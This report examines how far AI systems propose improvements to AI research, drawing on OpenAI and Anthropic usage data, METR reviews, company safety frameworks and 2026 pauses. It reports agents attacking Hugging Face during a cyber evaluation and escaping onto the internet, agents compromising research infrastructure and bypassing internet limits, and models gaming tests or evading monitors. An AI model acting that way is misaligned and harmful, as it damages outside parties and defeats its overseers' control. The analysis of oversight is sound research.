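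The few swap tests so far have mixed results. In MetaRSI, a system that also updates its own method of improvement, the original method added 4.9 points to a released system, and the updated method added 7.2 points to an identical copy. STOP, an earlier program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other code, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5. AIDE² compared a research agent that an AI system had discovered with one that people had designed, giving each three runs from the same starting point. The agents finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the result inconclusive.

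One successful swap test shows that a proposer improved once. Gains compound only if later updates to the proposer help at least as much as earlier ones. Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which each update must help more than the last. In MetaRSI, the update added 2.3 points. To meet the stricter definition, the next update would have to add more than 2.3 points from the same starting system, and the one after that would have to add still more, counting the resources used in every failed attempt.

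Two of the 26 studies come close to this design. Each gave proposers from several successive rounds the same system to improve, and the later proposers did better. Neither study states that the budgets were equal, so the later proposers may have done better because they used more compute.

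## What developers report about their own use

All the experiments so far took place under conditions that researchers set up. Two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also published figures on how their own research staff use AI systems from day to day. Staff can use AI heavily without asking it for proposals, because an AI system can write code, run a test or find a bug without suggesting how to make AI more capable. Most of the work the companies describe is of these kinds, and neither has published a count of the AI proposals it has adopted.

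### Agent use at OpenAI

When OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, it also released data on its research organisation. At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. According to OpenAI, by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. OpenAI had earlier found that median use, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher among research staff in June 2026 than in November 2025, and 27 times higher among engineers.

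OpenAI also compared the total time agents run with the total time people work. Until June, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday and points out that many agents run at once, including ones that other agents have started. Four agents that each run for four hours add 16 hours to the total, whether or not they find anything.

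OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research work, using a classification from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The table illustrates the phases using the kernel change in the speedrun.

| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing to work on speed rather than on data |
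| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Suggesting kernels that fetch less from memory |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the kernels |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving | Training the model with the new kernels |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Checking that the loss still reaches 3.28 |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Submitting the record |

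In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small part of the total.

This is weaker evidence about proposals than it may seem. A proposal for a new kernel or optimizer belongs under "design", while high-level planning belongs mostly under "decide", so agents could contribute many ideas without doing much planning. Proposals are also short. An agent might describe ten ideas in 1,000 tokens and then use a million tokens writing the code, reading error messages and trying again. Proposals would then make up about 0.1% of its output, even if every idea it tested was its own.

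OpenAI's data on human intervention show more directly how much the agents depend on people. The company had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, using only tasks whose true outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

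An intervention could be anything from a corrected file name to a completely new approach. If a researcher suggested the approach that worked, the agent was carrying out her idea. The tasks in the sample are also probably easier than research in general, because OpenAI left out cases where it was unclear whether the agent had succeeded, and success is often hard to judge in open-ended projects.

The clearest change in OpenAI's daily work is in troubleshooting. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is good evidence because it is based on what researchers did rather than what they said about their productivity. However, it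 only covers help with getting experiments to run and doesn't show how researchers decide which ones to try.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew considerably over that time, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to agents.

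### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

Eleven days after OpenAI published its data, Anthropic introduced a prototype measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from AL0 to AL5, also from Epoch AI. Epoch AI compiled its own list of more than sixty research tasks from published literature and brainstorming, then rated how far current systems automate each one. It called the result a first attempt.

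Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels and gives Anthropic's results for August 2026. The shares in the table come from those results.

| Level | What Claude does | What people do | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or helps with parts of a task | Most of the task | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | More than 64% |
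| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, plans the work, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | Nothing | None |

In February 2026, the share at AL4 was less than 1%.

"Leads" therefore describes how much of a task Claude completes, not where the idea came from. A researcher might ask Claude to replace one optimizer with another throughout a large codebase and test the result, or to make the training script faster in any way it can. Claude could lead on both tasks, but only the second requires it to come up with ideas. In principle, Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while people supplied every idea. Claude chooses the problem only at AL5, which it has not reached in any area Anthropic measured.

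According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic produced the ratings by first collecting about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It organised them into 542 groups at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

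The rise from under 1% to 26% may make the change look more sudden than it was, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. Suppose that the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is 75% of the work, and that Claude's share rose from 65% in February to 80% in August on 26 tasks out of 100 and stayed the same, below 75%, on the rest. The index would rise from zero to 26%, but Claude's average share across all 100 tasks would rise by only about four percentage points.

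Taking the task list from July could also exaggerate the rise. Anthropic notes that its staff use Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. People probably gave Claude much more of this work in July than in February. A February list would contain fewer jobs that suit Claude especially well, so the measured increase might be smaller.

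Using a Claude model to rate Claude's work is a weakness, but the February result is somewhat reassuring. If the judge often misclassified collaboration as leadership, it should have done so in February too, assuming it rated both months the same way. However, errors are most likely near the boundary between the two categories, and more of the work may have been close to that boundary by August.

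It is also unclear how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the people who started the agents have to judge the quality of the research themselves. With so many agents, they probably read the results far more often than the work behind them.

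### More ideas and more code than people can handle

Anthropic has more new ideas than it can pursue, but its June 2026 account of its own research does not separate Claude's ideas from those of employees. Some of the extra ideas may come from employees who now have time to think because Claude writes their code, or who propose more ambitious projects because they expect Claude to do most of the work.

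One employee said that people have the ideas, and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. This is one person's impression, but it fits Anthropic's assessment that Claude is still well behind people at choosing goals. It also fits Anthropic's test of next steps in research sessions, where Claude's suggestions were usually worse than the researcher's when the researcher was already on a good track.

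Claude regularly contributes ideas to smaller decisions. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and a person would have needed an estimated two to three days. Claude had to think of possible causes, test them and drop the wrong ones, much as it would with ideas for a faster training script. But the fix only got the jobs running again, so it was not a proposal for making AI more capable.

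Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions too, and it counted a session as a success only if the user did not need to correct the agent. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's, which allows interventions, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable.

Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of their quality.

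However, the number of lines matters for review. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code and they now produce eight times as much, reading it all at the same speed would take her whole working day. It is therefore unsurprising that human review became a bottleneck and that Anthropic gave part of the job to an automated reviewer. The company also reports that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly equal, though its staff do not all agree. Even if better code needs fewer corrections, someone still has to read it to find what needs correcting.

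One of Anthropic's examples comes close to a count of adopted changes. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes repaired a service and did not improve a model or the way Anthropic trains one, but they show that Anthropic can count changes that fall into a clear category.

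### How much more staff think they produce

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams on how much AI helps them. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the real gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered how the question could mislead them, and developers can overestimate how much AI helps.

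If a researcher used to spend half her time writing code and Claude made the coding instantaneous, her output on the same projects would only double. It would quadruple if she also did everything else in half the time, or if coding had originally taken up three quarters of her time instead of half. A fourfold gain is therefore possible without any proposals from Claude, but only for someone who used to spend most of the day on work that Claude can now do or greatly speed up.

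METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which asked a different question. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used that survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

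METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults with this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question stood in a table about abilities that the company did not expect to see within three months.
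- Five employees first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the eleven who had chosen "unlikely".

After these conversations, four of the five agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it still considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. These included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of research.

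The March poll avoids some of these problems. It had eight times as many respondents and produced an estimate of how much their output had grown instead of a yes or no. But METR's more general objection applies to both. Its own controlled trials with software developers led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

The two surveys could also be biased in opposite directions. The February survey's wording made it easier to say that Claude could not yet do a researcher's job. In the March poll, people who enjoy working with Claude may have remembered the tasks it finished in minutes more readily than the hours they spent on its mistakes.

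Later estimates are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model in the autumn of 2026 estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that a few months earlier. These figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, so they are less reliable than the March poll. The employees with access to the best model may also have been those with the most use for it.

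A twelvefold gain would mean any work AI does not speed up took at most a twelfth of these people's time, or about 8%, before they used AI. Anthropic thinks setting the direction of research is a single-digit percentage of the work, so a gain that large is not impossible. But it would leave almost no time for meetings, waiting on experiments or reading what the agents produce. Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier, so most of the reported gain either did not exist or did not lead to better models.

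### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimates of 12 come from an 11-week investigation by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR found that people remained in control of the research and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarising one of METR's conclusions, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

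This is the best available answer to how much AI systems propose, because METR could examine more than one kind of evidence and did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of it. The words "on its own" do not exclude proposals that a researcher and Claude work out together, which may be common.

METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Anthropic had described human review as a bottleneck five months earlier. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because a shortage of reviewers can slow a company without stopping it, and automated review may have eased the shortage in the meantime.

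Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. If so, Anthropic would be very unlikely to publish a list of the changes that helped most, including any that Claude suggested.

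Anthropic's incentives make an outside view valuable. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models do a growing share of the research. But it also has to decide whether its models have reached thresholds that would require more safeguards, which gives it a reason to find that they do less. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which would mean Anthropic's assessment was too low.

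METR's earlier review adds a reason to worry about speed even before there is evidence that AI systems make good proposals. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, progress could accelerate enormously even with people setting the overall direction. The Automation Index could capture much of this change, because Claude can reach AL4 without choosing the problem.

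### What a count of adopted proposals would need

Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish measurements like its own, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. OpenAI thinks companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Most of what is known about other developers comes from single cases, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and general claims, such as Elon Musk's about Grok. We can't tell from either what share of a developer's improvements begins with an AI system.

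Even OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports are hard to compare, although both draw on Epoch AI's work. OpenAI counts the tokens that agents produce in each phase, while Anthropic rates how much of each kind of task Claude does. A company whose agents wrote long, wasteful programs would appear more automated by OpenAI's method but not by Anthropic's. METR has suggested that Anthropic also report how the efficiency of its algorithms changes over time and how much it spends on different research inputs. Those figures would help measure the pace of research, but not establish who had the ideas.

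To measure how much an AI system's suggestions improved a new model, a developer would have to record who first suggested each change in the training recipe and how much the change helped at full scale. Counting the changes alone could mislead. If a new recipe contained 30 changes suggested by an AI system, each worth 0.5%, and 10 suggested by people, each worth 5%, the AI system would have suggested three quarters of the changes but contributed less than a quarter of the improvement, adding up the percentages.

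It would sometimes be hard to tell who suggested what. An idea of Claude's that a researcher rejects may lead her to a better one, or she may describe half an idea that Claude then completes. But the companies have records of many of these conversations, and Anthropic has already used its work records to build the Automation Index. A model would probably have to sort through the conversations, and people could check a sample of the results. A developer could then publish the AI system's share of the improvement without describing any of the changes, so its competitors would learn little about how to copy them.

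## Deciding which proposals are safe to adopt

Before a developer adopts a proposal, it has to judge whether the proposal works and whether adopting it is safe. A proposal works if it raises capability or lowers cost enough to justify the effort of adopting it. Adopting it is safe if it doesn't add an unacceptable risk of serious harm through the model's own behaviour, misuse, or what the developer later builds with the model. Most of the experiments described so far tested only whether proposals worked.

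Judging whether a proposal works and judging whether it is safe require different evidence. A change to a training recipe works if it helps on average, and a few repeated runs can usually show whether it does. Safety often depends on rare events. If a developer runs n independent tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000. If the developer's agents then work through a million tasks a day, they could fail 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks.

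### Three invented proposals

Suppose an AI system makes the three proposals in the table. The proposals are invented and the times are rough guesses.

| Proposal | What the developer can check | Time to check | What it could miss | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel that takes 20% less time and must give the same outputs | Outputs of the old and new kernels on many inputs | Hours to days | Errors on rare inputs | Minutes, but models trained with it need checking |
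| A post-training reward for agents that finish coding tasks sooner | Task scores, and behaviour on other tasks | Days to train, weeks to examine | Rare bad behaviour, or good behaviour only in tests | Minutes to return to the old model, weeks to retrain |
| An architecture that does more of its reasoning in hidden states and less in words | Scores, costs, and how often reviewers find known faults | Months, including pre-training | Motives and mistakes that the written reasoning would have revealed | Minutes to return to the old model, months to build another |

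For the kernel, the two judgements are almost the same. If the outputs are the same, the model behaves as it did before. Even if a million comparisons found no mismatch, the error rate could still be about three per million, so a training run that used the kernel ten billion times could contain 30,000 wrong results. Most of these would probably either do no harm or cause a visible jump in the loss. The developer can reasonably leave this decision to automatic tests.

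The proposed reward may be unsafe for the same reason it works. An agent can finish sooner by writing better code, but also by not asking for permission or by using access it was supposed to leave alone. The task score would rise either way, even without reward hacking. The developer therefore has to examine behaviour separately, on tasks where overstepping would save time. A clean result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites AI's growing ability to detect and manipulate testing as a reason the company can't guarantee that its models will stay within acceptable risk.

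The proposed architecture could pass every behavioural test and still be a bad choice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use that text as evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new safeguards, including automated investigators that examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

A developer could plant 100 known faults in each model's work to estimate how much the new architecture would reduce reviewers' ability to find faults. If reviewers found 90 with the old architecture and 60 with the new one, they would be missing four times as many. The test would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant. Missing more faults would also affect every later decision, because the developer would have poorer evidence about the next reward or scaffold. The developer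 should therefore demand a larger benefit from this proposal than from the kernel, even if the new model has never misbehaved.

### Safe changes that are unsafe together

A developer can judge every proposal correctly and still end up with an unsafe system. Suppose it compares each new version with the previous one and rejects the change if the agents' rate of permission violations rises by more than 5%. Thirty changes that each raise the rate by 4% would all pass, but together they would more than triple it, since 1.04³⁰ is about 3.2. Comparing each new version with a fixed earlier one would prevent this.

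Two changes can also undermine each other's justification. The developer might accept the new reward because reviewers can read the agents' reasoning and would notice if the agents began to overstep. It might accept the new architecture because agents rarely overstep, which makes reading their reasoning seem less important. Each argument holds only if the other change isn't made, so both fail if different teams approve the two changes in the same month.

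Testing combinations would help, but 30 proposals form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Testing the whole system at regular intervals is more practical. This can reveal a problem, though the developer then has to work out which changes caused it.

### When the capability gain is the hazard

Even a proposal with no hidden fault can add risk by making AI more capable. The invented kernel would let a developer run a quarter more agents on the same chips. If those agents do AI research, the next model may arrive sooner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company tracks self-improvement because new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system, could appear faster than its oversight can identify and deal with them.

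OpenAI's example of dangerous speed is a new generation of models every four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024. At the 2024 pace, a six-week safety review would leave 14 weeks to act on the findings before the next generation. At the four-week pace, the next generation would arrive two weeks before the review finished. AI systems could speed up the reviews too, and OpenAI expects them to soon do most of its security work. But the developer would then depend on AI systems to assess changes that AI systems had proposed.

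Whether a proposal is safe to adopt also depends on how the developer uses the gain. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A kernel that cut the running cost by a fifth would more than cover that. The developer could spend the savings on better oversight, but if it spends them elsewhere, oversight could fall further behind.

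### How far staged testing and reversal help

Developers have a good reply to these worries. They can try a proposal on a small model, then on a few agents with narrow permissions, and only then more widely. If something goes wrong, they can return to the previous version. If an adopted change causes h units of harm a day, the total damage is roughly

h × (days until someone notices + days until the developer reverses it)

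Small stages keep h low, and a saved copy of the old model keeps the second delay short. This works very well for the kernel. It is also a good argument against requiring proof of safety before every adoption, because that would stop nearly all useful changes.

The reply is weaker when the harm happens during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the model had exploited an unknown vulnerability and escaped onto the internet. OpenAI could shut the agents down, but it could not reverse an attack on another company's computers.

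Some faults also appear only later, for instance when thousands of agents work together or one agent works for a week. A trial with ten agents for a day provides little evidence about either. By the time the developer notices such a fault, the model may have written training data, code and safety assessments for its successor, which would remain even if the developer restored the old model.

Reversing course also becomes harder over time. A developer that regrets the new architecture after a week loses little by going back. After a year, its customers and later research depend on the new models, and going back would leave it far behind its rivals. The developer would then be tempted to read ambiguous evidence as a reason to continue.

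### What company frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table summarises OpenAI's April 2025 text, Anthropic's July 2026 text, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What the company commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
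| OpenAI, Critical | It is a superhuman research agent, or it brings a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | Security projects, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments and external review, with delays only under certain conditions |
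| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Adequate security, and a safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind, automation | It could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with a higher recommended level of security |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one for deployment but not for further development. It could therefore train a model with the new reward before making a safety case for deploying that model.

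OpenAI has the strictest response, but part of its Critical threshold may come too late. If a model generation takes four weeks and that speed must last three months to count as sustained, three new generations would arrive before this part of the threshold was met. The superhuman research agent is meant as an earlier sign, but it is hard to say when an agent qualifies. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion and certifies itself. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 documentation listed an outside evaluator for every tracked category except self-improvement.

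OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities has already caused this kind of dispute. After the Hugging Face attack, Wildeford argued that if such an attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that reaching the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra.

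Anthropic's threshold depends on the overall pace of progress. If a normal year of progress improved AI systems as much as a ninefold increase in compute would, doubled progress would match an increase of about 81 times. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet this condition, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. Under this reading, AI systems could come to supply most of the improvements without triggering this part of the threshold, as long as human contributions declined at the same time.

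Anthropic has also weakened its promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has committed to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that the company remains free to pause in other cases.

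### Whether anyone must review a single proposal

None of the three frameworks requires a review of each proposal. They are about models, deployments and the pace of progress.

Google DeepMind comes closest, because when it finishes a post-training run, it checks whether the model has gained important capabilities since the last fully assessed version. Because this baseline is fixed, many small gains can add up to trigger a new assessment. But the check is for capability gains, so it could miss a change that only made behaviour worse.

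OpenAI reviews new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpectedly large capability gains, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, including those it uses only internally. A fine-tuned version of a model below the High level ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant capability gain.

Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry list code review as a likely defence against sabotage by AI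 systems. Code review would apply to individual changes, but it would not settle whether a change that worked as described was wise.

It makes sense not to review most proposals individually. A committee could not examine thousands of kernels and settings, especially when human review is already a bottleneck. The architecture is different because it could make every later judgement less reliable without changing capability, so a threshold based on capability would not catch it. Developers could reserve senior review for the few proposals that are hard to reverse or that reduce their ability to check later ones.

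### How strong the evidence has to be

At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models were not trained with dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because AI systems might by then do much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic wants the assessment to consider whether those systems could have manipulated the key evidence. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an assessment good.

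In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research at the time, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons, but would probably have rejected it based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic's method could easily lead to a wrong conclusion about a more capable model.

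Company leaders also make the final decisions. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wants safety rules to be mandatory.

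### Restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether developers would stop work they considered valuable. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and, on 20 July, temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some work resumed under tighter controls, and OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

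OpenAI restrained its own work while still developing the rules for doing so. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, and that on 1 September the company placed Astra at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It began a limited release two days later. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, but in mid-August it was still promising a revision that would bring its new safeguards together.

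The restrictions on Astra also slowed OpenAI less than they seemed to. OpenAI cut reinforcement-learning compute for Astra's class by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, but other models received about 85% of the freed compute. This raised their allocation by 17.2%, which implies that they already had about three times as much compute as Astra's class and that the total fell by only about 2%.

This is one week at one company, and most of the Astra experiments in the preceding weeks had tested safety and security improvements, so the 59.2% doesn't measure how much capability research OpenAI gave up. But one would expect such a shift when researchers have valuable chips and a long list of ideas. Moving the work to weaker models was a success if the danger lay in Astra's own abilities, but it would have done little to slow the improvement loop, since researchers could later apply to Astra what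 they learned from the other models. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute under new controls.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

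All these interruptions followed security incidents or worrying findings about cyber capabilities. None is known to have resulted from a self-improvement threshold or from the rejection of a particular proposal. The interruptions are good evidence that developers will make real sacrifices after something goes wrong, but weaker evidence that they would turn down a profitable change when its danger is still uncertain.

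OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because the company acted on tests before release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI may still use the model in its own research.

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It had not announced an end to the pause by early October, and it is unclear whether the pause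 has ended since.

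## How better proposals would change the speed of progress

Better proposals help a developer if they arrive sooner or are worth more. Either way, overall progress usually speeds up by less than the proposals improve, because the rest of the research still takes time. It can speed up much more if each improvement also makes the next one easier to find.

### When only part of the work gets faster

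Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that this part took, and s is the factor by which it gets faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that proposing ideas takes 10% of research time. If an AI system made every proposal instantly, the other 90% of the work would take as long as before, so research would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast.

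Now suppose, again with made-up numbers, that AI makes 75% of the work ten times faster, including most of the coding and analysis. Research would then go about 3.1 times as fast. Even if that 75% took no time at all, research would go only four times as fast.

Raising the success rate of proposals may help a developer more than getting them instantly. Suppose testing takes 60% of research time and better proposals double the success rate, so each improvement needs half as many tests. With these invented numbers, research would go 1/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.43, times as fast.

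In practice, failed ideas take up a lot of researchers' time. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that most of this time went into ideas that did not work, and that METR considers the estimate very uncertain.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another, but a researcher can think of the next idea while an experiment runs. If the chips are already running experiments all day, instant proposals save no time. The developer then benefits only if the new proposals are better than the ones already in the queue.

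### More ideas or better choices

Assume that the values of an AI system's ideas are normally distributed, and that a developer can measure an idea's value exactly by testing it. If the developer tests 10 independent ideas, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the system's average idea. The best of 100 will be about 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The second tenfold increase in testing therefore adds less than the first.

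The value of these gains depends on how much worse the average proposal is than what the developer already has. In Karpathy's experiment, about one change in 35 helped. If the quality of proposals is normally distributed, the existing code was about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average proposal. A developer who tested ten such proposals would find nothing useful about three times in four. Testing more proposals can still bring large gains, even when most fail. The best of 100 would beat the existing code by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 by about 1.3.

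The ideas also have to differ from one another. When Si and colleagues had an agent generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. The best of 200 ideas is about 2.7 standard deviations above average, while the best of 4,000 distinct ideas would be about 3.6 above.

METR found a similar limit when it gave six AI models a highly optimised speedrun script and budgets of up to $10,000. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

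If each test takes weeks, the developer may be able to test only one of its N ideas, so it has to predict which is best. The chosen idea's expected value is the best-of-N figure multiplied by ρ, the correlation between predicted and true value. The correlations in the table are invented.

| Ideas to choose from | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

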